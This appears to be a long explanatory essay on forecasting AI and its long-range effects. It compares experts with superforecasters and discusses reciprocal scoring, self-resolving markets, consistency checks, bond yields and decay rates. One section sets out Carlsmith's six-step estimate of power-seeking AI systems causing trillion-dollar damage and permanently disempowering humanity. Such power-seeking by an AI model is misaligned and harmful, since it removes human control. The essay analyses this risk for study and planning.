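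LEAP also provides a reason not to rely on a single expert. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in the forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to disagreement among experts. If variation is measured as variance, someone who consults one expert will get a spread about 30% narrower than the whole panel's (since √0.5 is about 0.71).

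### Subject knowledge or forecasting skill

Specialists may forecast better because they know the mechanisms. A generalist asked about drilling in New Mexico might extend the historical rate over 10,000 years, but the experts knew that drillers would exhaust the gas within a few centuries. In Tetlock's 25-year study, specialists were also clearly better than generalists at forecasting new nuclear powers, though no better at forecasting changes of borders.

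The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their measured record, which comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years. Nobody has shown that their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the tournament's short-range questions, so those results give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

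Both groups can also be wrong in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In the eighth wave of LEAP, the median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR's result of 8 May 2026 already put the task length at that success rate at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings away, and at a doubling time of seven months AI would reach it in early 2027. Either group may still be right, but only if progress slows soon.

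It makes sense to use specialists and superforecasters for different parts of the work. Specialists should list the ways the event could happen and what each requires. Superforecasters can check the resulting probabilities against base rates and ask whether the total is plausible. Both groups should then give a probability. If their answers differ as much as they do on extinction, whoever writes the forecast should report them separately. Nobody has evidence to justify choosing between 3% and 0.38%, and a pooled figure of 1% or 2% would hide that.

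### Faults that show in the answers

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The Southwest team came to its session with a draft tree that had a total of 4.06%. When the interviewer asked each member for an intuitive estimate before going through the parts, one answered 4.1%. People don't have intuitions to a tenth of a per cent, so he was almost certainly repeating the draft. His answers about the parts then also came to 4.1%, but this match doesn't confirm the estimate.

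The Washington A team shows a similar fault. Two members gave the same probabilities for the four futures (21%, 18%, 11% and 50%) and the same figures for the chance of an intrusion, although the interviewer had asked for individual answers. Two people working independently would be very unlikely to both arrive at 21% and 18%, so the team had at most three opinions, and averaging all four members' answers counts one opinion twice. To test for anchoring in a larger group, a forecaster can split it in half at random, show each half different background figures, and see whether its answers move toward the figures it saw.

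Round numbers are often placeholders for "small" or "about even". The Southwest team's draft gave a 0.1% chance of an intrusion if technology declined steadily, but the members' own estimates averaged 11.3%. The draft figure had apparently meant only that somebody thought the risk was negligible. People also round dates. If a third of respondents write 2050, the median can stay there while opinion shifts by several years, then jump. A forecaster should therefore look at all the answers as well as the median, and ask people who give a very small probability whether they would accept half or double that number.

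Self-selection is easier to detect from who answered than from what they said. Sandia's letter invited people to nominate themselves, and those who want to spend weeks thinking about buried waste may find the danger more interesting, and more likely, than others do. LEAP's public sample is mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier research. The institute reweights it to represent the country, but people who enjoy answering surveys may still think differently about technology from people of the same age and income who ignore them. AI Impacts could compare respondents with everyone it had invited because it kept the full list. Anyone planning an elicitation should also keep a full list, and ask a few of the people who decline for a single estimate.

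## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

The experts and superforecasters who disagree about extinction by 2100 can't settle the matter by comparing track records, because nobody has one on such questions. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists what research on AI forecasting needed most, and they ranked ways to check forecasts before they fully resolve among the highest priorities. Six years later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the field still lacks resolved forecasts for calibration.

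Researchers have proposed several ways to score forecasts before the outcome is known. Each scores forecasters on something observable now that should correlate with accuracy, but a forecaster can also score well on each without being accurate.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring compares a forecast with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting forecasters with strong track records, dividing them into two groups that can't communicate, and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the obvious one to converge on.

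Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could converge on an answer that takes little thought. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by switching alone. If one of them always does the modelling and the other two know it, only 500 million remains stable. This assumes that people who do careful work arrive at the same number, which is plausible for next month's oil price but much less so for outcomes over the next century.

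In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about the end of that month, including oil prices, the weather and Covid cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and offered $100 prizes in each. In one group the prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores, in another to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and in the control group to people drawn at random. The table gives median errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

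| Group | Error of central estimates | Error across five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For central estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the real outcome. It did slightly worse, by a statistically significant margin, when the researchers also counted the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles. This matters beyond fifty years because the outer percentiles are often what a forecaster most needs to get right.

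A larger reason not to extend the result to 2100 is that the superforecasters in the experiment were themselves competing for accuracy on outcomes less than four weeks away. Participants who predicted their forecasts were therefore indirectly predicting the outcomes. In a tournament about 2100, each group would be predicting the forecasts of people who were in turn predicting theirs.

A second study had no such link to the outcome. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American Covid deaths under 13 possible policies, and the researchers paid them for matching the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Yet the combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the true figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and nearly 317,000 for the first nine months of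 2021. Both teams also thought highly of a three-week stay-at-home order, which ranked first among the single policies, though several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. (The later studies did support some of the other rankings, and they defined the orders less strictly.)

Karger and colleagues list ways to exploit the method. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers, so organisers should keep membership secret. Forecasters could put in little effort, so organisers should make them explain their reasoning to teammates. A forecaster might also ignore something she knows because she expects the other team to miss it. Large teams reduce this incentive because they are less likely to miss things. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

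Large teams don't help when everyone has read the same article but one forecaster draws a different conclusion from it. Suppose she gives full automation of labour a 30% chance by 2100 but expects the other team's median to be 10%. She does best by reporting 10%. If everyone on both teams believes 30% but wrongly thinks the others believe 10%, the published forecast will be 10%. The method is therefore open to the objection that it rewards consensus, and choosing forecasters with good records answers this only if they trust each other to be unbiased. In an anonymous survey after the Covid study, 7 of the 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though by only about 15% on average.

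In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for questions that nobody can score any other way. They acknowledge that the gains may be limited to planning one to five years ahead, but argue that even this would be very valuable.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) tries to avoid lazy agreement by having people forecast in sequence, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast then stands in for the truth. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else earns money according to how much her forecast improved on the one before it. If the organisers want 40 scored forecasts on average and 10 flat fees, they set the chance of closing at 1 in 50.

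A forecaster who just repeats the current forecast earns nothing, because she hasn't improved it. Bluffing is the more serious danger, because later forecasters see the bluff and may believe it. In the researchers' example, the market stands at 50% and a forecaster's private information moves her to 49%. The next person knows almost nothing, and that person's forecast settles the market. If the forecaster honestly reports 49%, she scores −0.69 (higher is better). If she claims 99% and the next person believes her, she scores about −0.06, because the rule rewards agreement more when both forecasts are confident.

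The flat fees are meant to prevent this by ensuring that a minimum number of people forecast between her and anyone who settles her payment. If each of these people has information of their own, their combined evidence outweighs her bluff. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while the others are honest.

The proof requires everyone to start from the same prior probabilities and to hold evidence that is independent of everyone else's, given the outcome. Long-range AI forecasters satisfy neither condition well. Most of them have read the same surveys and the same few models, so ten more people may add hardly any new evidence, and a confident early claim could survive to the end. The sceptics and worriers whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together in 2023 plainly started from different priors, and eight weeks of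 discussion did not give them shared ones.

Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design on real people. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, describes a market on whether published experiments would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid out on the final prices, which turned out to be right about 75% of the time. But the traders had thought they were betting on the replications. According to the review, the market would have been "a bubble without a fundamental value" if they had known that only the final price mattered.

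### Probabilities that contradict each other

Forecasts can be checked against each other for consistency before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, an 80% chance by 2100 and, when asked separately, a 30% chance of first arriving between those dates. Her forecasts can't all be right, because the first and last imply a 70% chance by 2100, not 80%.

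A trader could turn the missing ten points into a certain profit. He sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2100. He then buys two tickets from her that also pay $1, one on arrival by 2050 for 40 cents and one on arrival between 2050 and 2100 for 30 cents. He is now 10 cents ahead and keeps it either way, because they owe each other $1 if AGI arrives by 2100 and nothing if it doesn't.

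The interviewer can also ask how likely AGI is by 2100 if it hasn't come by 2050, which is harder to answer by simple arithmetic. Her first two figures, 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, imply (0.80 − 0.40)/0.60, or 67%. If she says 50%, her chance for 2100 should have been 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50, which is 70% again. Together, the two checks suggest that she should reconsider the 80%, though neither proves it. A forecaster who said 4%, 7% and 3% would pass both checks but might be much further from the truth.

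*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) examines whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. Language models answered sets of logically related questions, and their inconsistency was measured by the profit a trader could guarantee from the contradictions in their answers. On this measure, a contradiction of the same size counts for more when one of the probabilities is very small. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the trader's profit is 0.01, but if it gives 1% and 89%, which also miss 100% by ten points, the profit is nearly 0.06. This makes sense for extinction forecasts, where the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters more than the difference between 50% and 51%.

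They then compared each model's consistency with its Brier score on questions that resolved in mid-2024. Checks on conditional probabilities, like the one about 2100 given no AGI by 2050, predicted accuracy best. Inconsistency on the simplest of these correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was far less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 on the same two sets of questions.

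Part of this result may only reflect that better models are better in general, because error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and their questions all resolved within months. They propose extending the method to longer horizons and have published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028.

The correlation between consistency and accuracy could also disappear if forecasters were rewarded for consistency. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its own answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it had used, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably improve. A forecaster can pass seven of the ten checks by answering 50% to every question. Organisers should therefore ask related questions at different times, mixed in with others,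 and ask people who contradict themselves to revisit their reasoning, rather than give prizes for consistency.

### Questions that come due early

Forecasters can also answer questions that resolve within a few years. The 2022 persuasion tournament included many of these, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Four of the AI questions were about benchmarks. Three covered tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, on which language models scored higher than most participants expected. The fourth covered the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

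| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, since all four reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts' picture of AI by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios, as one could if the results were independent, would give about 65 to 1.

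The experts' advantage also disappears on other subjects. In 2024, green hydrogen cost far more than both groups had expected, and machines captured far less carbon dioxide from the air. The experts were further off on both. They had forecast a hydrogen price of $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts may expect technology in general to advance faster than superforecasters do, which would have helped their forecasts on AI and hurt those on climate.

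The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. But the questions measured skill poorly, so this result doesn't show that short-range skill is irrelevant to forecasts for 2100. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, and individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "continue the trend". If forecasters could score well on most of the 38 questions by predicting that little would happen, their scores can't show who understands what will happen over a century.

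A better milestone is one that the rival views disagree about. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2100. She thinks some result has a 50% chance of occurring by 2030 if AGI will arrive by 2100, and a 10% chance if it won't. Seeing the result would raise her estimate from 30% to 68% (0.15/0.22), and not seeing it by 2030 would lower her estimate to 19%. Forecasters should write down these conditional probabilities before 2030, because afterwards it is easy to say that the result never mattered. One tournament question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

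People can also game questions that resolve early. An organiser who picks easy milestones, or a forecaster who answers only the questions she has looked into, can build an excellent record that is weak evidence of skill at forecasting 2100.

### Tests on the past

A language model trained only on text written before 1927 could in principle forecast the events of 1976, and anyone could grade its answers the same day. A historian in 2026 can't make the same forecasts because she knows what happened. The model could also make thousands of fifty-year forecasts, which no human forecaster has done.

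So far, most tests of this sort cover months. Paleka and colleagues used only events that happened after their models' training data ended and were resolved before September 2024. Later tests use newer models and questions, but the horizon still can't be longer than the time since the training data ended. Models are also hard to compare, because a more capable model may score worse if its training data stopped earlier and it had to forecast further ahead.

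A fifty-year test requires training a model from scratch on old text. There is far less old text than modern text, and later knowledge can leak in through a modern preface, a wrongly dated newspaper or the choice of which books to digitise. Paleka and colleagues already find it difficult to test models on past events when nobody knows exactly what the training data contain. Even with clean data, a developer who knows what happened could try a hundred versions of the model and publish only the one with the best forecasts. To prevent this, the developer should fix the questions and the method in advance and test the model on several starting dates.

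Even a good result on fifty-year forecasts from 1926 would cover only one stretch of history. A method that worked on population or electricity in that period may not work on AGI, for which there are no past outcomes.

### Bets that pay in fifty years

An ordinary prediction market needs none of these substitutes if its traders are willing to wait for the outcome, but a long wait greatly reduces the present value of any winnings. At 4% interest, $100 due in 50 years is worth about $14 today (100/1.04^50).

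Suppose a ticket pays $100 in 2076 if AGI exists by then. Since $14 in bonds would grow to about $100 by 2076, a trader who thinks AGI has a 60% chance should pay no more than 60% of $14, or $8.40. If the ticket costs $50, she won't buy it even though she thinks the implied 50% chance is too low, because $50 in bonds would grow to $355 by 2076, while the ticket would return $60 on average. Traders who think 50% is too high have the same problem with a ticket that pays if AGI doesn't exist by then. The price can therefore stay wrong for decades.

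An exchange could fix much of this by investing the stakes and paying winners with interest. Traders would still need to trust the exchange to survive until 2076, and many would prefer to choose their own investments. No exchange could pay anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. Traders could sell their tickets before 2076, but someone who plans to sell in 2031 cares mainly about what other traders will believe in 2031, which is the same weakness that reciprocal scoring has.

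### What long-term interest rates imply about AI

Investors already commit large sums for decades when they buy long-term government bonds. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that the prices of these bonds contain a forecast about transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. In both cases borrowers must offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to persuade people to lend. Long-term real rates should therefore rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will go well or badly.

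In the standard formula, the real rate is roughly:

r = ρ + θ·g

Here ρ is people's impatience, including their yearly chance of dying, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared real interest rates across countries with professional forecasts of growth, and found that rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. There is less evidence that fear of catastrophe raises rates. They also noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or they were making a mistake that others could profit from.

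How much probability could a low rate hide? Suppose that after transformative AI arrives, a bond's payment is worth nothing to its holder, because she is either dead or so rich that she doesn't need it. A bond due in 30 years then loses half its value if there is an even chance of transformative AI before it pays. This is close to the largest effect that AI could have through saving:

| Chance of transformative AI before the bond pays | Increase in 30-year real rate | Increase in 50-year real rate |
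|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 80% | 5.5 points | 3.3 points |

An 80% chance that AI will transform everyone's life within thirty years would be easy to see in bond prices, but a 10% chance would be undetectable. The estimate also depends on what the interest rate would be without AI, which nobody observes. If the 30-year real rate is 1.5% and would be 1% without AI, the extra half point is consistent with a 14% chance. If the rate would be zero without AI, the chance could be 36%. Interest rates are therefore decent evidence against near-certainty, but weak evidence about lower probabilities.

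Several objections weaken even this inference from real interest rates. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more while they still earn wages, which lowers rates. If a few owners receive most of the gains, the typical saver can't expect to get rich, and growth in world output is the wrong figure to use in the formula. Government borrowing and an ageing population also affect real rates, so a later rise would not by itself mean that investors had changed their minds about AI.

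Bond investors may not have thought much about transformative AI. In theory, an investor who knows better can get rich by betting against them, but she might have to hold the bet for decades. She benefits only if the others change their minds before the technology arrives. Otherwise, her winnings will come when she is dead or no longer needs them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* instead uses companies' spending on AI as evidence, calling it informed bets by people with something to lose. This spending is consistent with low interest rates, because a data centre can repay its owners within a few years even if AI is very useful but not transformative.

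Neither kind of investment lasts long enough to cover the later dates in the forecasts. American inflation-linked bonds last at most 30 years and British ones about 50, so their prices can't be used to check the nearly one-third of probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts place after 2076. Austria has sold 100-year bonds, but they pay a fixed sum in euros, so their price depends heavily on how much inflation investors expect until 2117.

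## Estimating effects that come decades later

Forecasting an effect of an uncertain event requires at least two probabilities, that of the event and that of the effect if the event happens. Suppose transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2076, and a 30% chance of ending most paid work within fifty years if it arrives. The chance that both happen is 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%. The second probability is usually harder to estimate, because the forecaster has to imagine that the technology exists and judge how people would respond.

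### Six steps to a catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, multiplied six such probabilities to estimate how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity by 2070, then about fifty years away. He chose that date partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can realistically be. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the steps above it coming true. The last column gives the pooled answers of superforecasters whom Good Judgment, a forecasting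 company, asked about the same steps in 2023.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
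| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith gave only 40% to the step about safe systems because he expected testing to reveal many faults before systems were put to use, and lawsuits and regulation to discourage companies from taking the risk. He thought smaller failures would probably give some warning before any failure did a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. But he also thought the least careful developers would go ahead anyway and put pressure on the rest to follow. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, though the report still gives the old figures for the steps.

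Splitting the question into steps shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters gave the first three steps together a 42% chance, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they were more worried than he was that people would have reason to build dangerous systems. Assuming those three steps happen, they gave the remaining three a 0.5% chance, compared with his 25%. They evidently expect people to contain the damage. They also doubt that losing power to AI would necessarily be a catastrophe, which is partly a question of values that evidence about AI may never settle.

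The superforecasters gave 1% when asked about all six steps together, five times the product of their answers for the separate steps. Combining different people's answers before multiplying may explain some of this gap. If one person gives two steps 90% each and another gives them 10% each, the average of their products is 41%, but the product of their averages is 25%. Multiplying each person's own figures before combining them is therefore better.

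The same superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of both. This question has fewer steps and allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe to happen, so the higher answer is unsurprising.

Small changes to every step can greatly change the product. Adding five percentage points to each of Carlsmith's figures raises the product from 5.1% to 8.4%, and subtracting five lowers it to 3.0%. Adding ten (with the last figure capped at 100%) gives 12.7%, which would be enough to account for his later revision. Adding five points to each of the superforecasters' figures raises their product from 0.2% to 0.7%, mostly because it doubles their 5% estimate for humanity losing power. Carlsmith's own tests with low and high inputs gave results from 1% to 40%.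 He adds that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, thinks the product depends too much on the number of steps. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability of about 50%. Whatever the subject, six such steps multiply to 1.6% and three to 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures.

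The standard example of this mistake, which Soares calls the multi-stage fallacy, is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each an even chance, and arrived at about 2%. But getting through the early stages would be evidence that Trump was a strong candidate, so Silver should have given the later stages higher probabilities.

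Suppose a chain has five steps, each with an 80% chance when considered alone. Multiplying these gives a 33% chance that all five happen. A commenter on *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on forecasting distant effects, uses the same figures to ask whether any long-term plan could pass such a test. The author replies that the steps often share causes, in which case 33% is too low.

Now suppose all five steps depend on whether governments cooperate, and there is a 70% chance that they do. Each step has a 95% chance if they cooperate and a 45% chance if they don't. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five is 0.70 × 0.95^5 + 0.30 × 0.45^5, or 55%. Someone who has seen four steps succeed should give the fifth 94%, because governments are then almost certainly cooperating. Multiplication is correct if the forecaster adjusts each step's probability for the success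 of the earlier steps. Soares doubts that people, including himself, adjust enough. His own quick estimates gave a 77% chance of catastrophe when he used three steps but 69% when he used six.

Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these give 4.6%, close to the original answer. This is a weak check, since he already knew the six-step result and admits that he had got used to thinking in six steps.

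Replying to Soares, he argues that some claims do have many parts. Estimating the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, for example, should involve multiplying several small numbers. Treating such a claim as a single step would make it look more likely than it is. He advises choosing steps that match separate uncertainties and making any shared cause its own step. In Silver's case, that would have meant asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. He also concedes part of the objection. Humanity is more likely to lose control altogether in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and he was considering raising his 40% for that reason.

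Soares also suggests writing a chain of conditions for the opposite outcome as a test. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are illustrative and not Soares's own estimates, yields a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions.

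If a chain of steps is enough to produce an outcome but other routes exist, the product of the steps' probabilities is a lower bound on the outcome's probability. Carlsmith's six steps are of this kind, and he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of them. If the outcome can't happen without every step, the product is an upper bound. Soares's chain for survival gives a ceiling of 22.5% only if all three conditions are necessary. A forecaster should say which kind of chain she has written, and then try to write one for the opposite outcome. If the two results leave a wide gap, she should be less confident than she would be with either number alone.

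### How long an effect lasts

Most effects, unlike extinction, can be cancelled by later events. A treaty signed in 2030 can affect the world of 2130 only if nobody has abandoned it, replaced it or made it irrelevant by then. If the chance of such a cancelling event is r each year, the chance that the effect survives t years is (1 − r)^t, which is approximately e^(−rt) when r is small.

| Yearly chance of cancellation | Effect survives 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
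|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37% | 14% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 0.7% | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.0135% | 99% | 99% | 87% | 26% |

For some effects, a forecaster can estimate r from history. If 61 of 100 comparable treaties signed a century ago are still in force, r is about 0.5% a year. That estimate may be good enough for forecasts to 2126. It also implies that under 1% of such treaties will last a millennium, which a hundred-year record can't confirm.

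Uncertainty about r also changes the shape of the curve. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 0.001%. The effect then has a 65% chance of surviving a century, only slightly more than if r were certain to be 0.5%. But its chance of surviving a millennium is over 10% instead of under 1%, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that r is 0.001%.

Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* applies this idea to a philosophical dispute. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future. Critics object that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney asks how fast effects would have to fade for the objection to succeed, and he compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is to give children vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy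 life by his count. The other is to reduce the risk of human extinction.

The value of the alternative depends on how much the money raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. Tarsney calls this increase p and deliberately estimates it low. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in a thousand years. He sets p at a hundredth of that fraction, 2 × 10^−14. This assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. Other estimates he cites imply values as high as 10^−7.

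If a surviving civilisation produces value v every year, the expected benefit is p times v, added up over all future years and reduced each year by the chance that something has cancelled it. The sum comes to:

p × v / r

With ten billion people in good health on Earth, v is ten billion healthy years annually. The long-term benefit then exceeds the 10,000 healthy years from vitamin A only if r is below 0.000002% a year, which means civilisation's expected lifespan would have to be about 50 million years. On these assumptions, the supplements are the better use of the money.

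The result changes if people settle other stars. In Tarsney's main model, settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. The total is then roughly proportional to 1/r^4 instead of 1/r. Reducing extinction risk is then the better option whenever r is below about 0.0135% a year (the last row of the table). Postponing settlement until 500 years from now lowers this threshold only slightly, to 0.0133%. A tenfold error in p changes it by a factor of only about 1.8 (the fourth root of ten).

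The answer therefore depends mostly on r and on whether anyone settles other star systems, both of which are hard to estimate. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving this century, which implies a yearly risk of 0.69%, about fifty times the threshold. Vitamin A would be much the better choice if the risk stayed that high forever, but the worse one if humanity got through a dangerous century and the risk then fell to almost nothing.

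Tarsney concludes that someone who simply maximises expected value should probably favour the distant future, but that on some plausible views of the world her reason would rest on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. The payoff is proportional to 1/r⁴, so if r were ten times lower than she thinks, the payoff would be 10,000 times larger. If she gives that possibility even one chance in a thousand, it supplies ten-elevenths of the expected value. Many people would refuse to let such a remote possibility decide the question, and the model can't show whether they are wrong.

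*When Decay Meets Stakes* adds a second discount because a forecaster may also be wrong about what an action will do in the first place. It assumes that a forecast's reliability falls as e^(−kh), where h is the horizon in years and k is the rate of decay. If k is 5% a year and the stakes grow in proportion to the horizon, reliability multiplied by stakes peaks at 20 years. If the stakes grow with the square of the horizon, the peak is at 40 years. If they grow exponentially at a rate above k, the product keeps rising, so the more distant future always counts for more.

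The 5% figure is invented. The essay proposes measuring k by asking chains of questions whose answers will be known a few years apart, such as whether countries adopt a safety standard by 2030 and whether laboratories then report more accidents by 2035. That could give a useful estimate for the next decade or two. But k surely differs between subjects, since the error in Tetlock's study grew much faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. As Tarsney notes, there is also no collection of forecasts made over a century ahead that could show whether k stays constant that long.

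### This century and the next thousand years

People who disagree about AI risk can agree on when advanced AI will arrive but not on how quickly its effects will follow. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 discussions between sceptics and people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, and the concerned participants were all experts. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned.

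The participants also said when they expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future. By then, AI would have at least as much power over people as people now have over other species. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that would still need humans, and some thought AI would need physical as well as cognitive abilities to do great harm.

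| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes any of several severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap shrinks from a factor of more than 160 to less than one and a half. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents this as evidence that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. That is right, but the longer horizon only partly explains why the answers converge, because the second question also covers more outcomes. The question about 2100 counted only human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The question about the next thousand years also counted AI causing the population to halve or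 average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10.

With that caution, one can turn the answers into hazard rates. The concerned group's figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.29% until 2100 and 0.03% afterwards. The sceptics' imply about 0.002% until 2100 and 0.04% afterwards. The two groups therefore seem to expect similar danger after 2100. The sceptics' estimated risk probably rises by less than these rates suggest, since their figure for 2100 leaves out the milder outcomes. A planner concerned only with the next fifty years has to choose between the two groups, but someone designing an institution to last for centuries could reach a similar conclusion from either group's figures.

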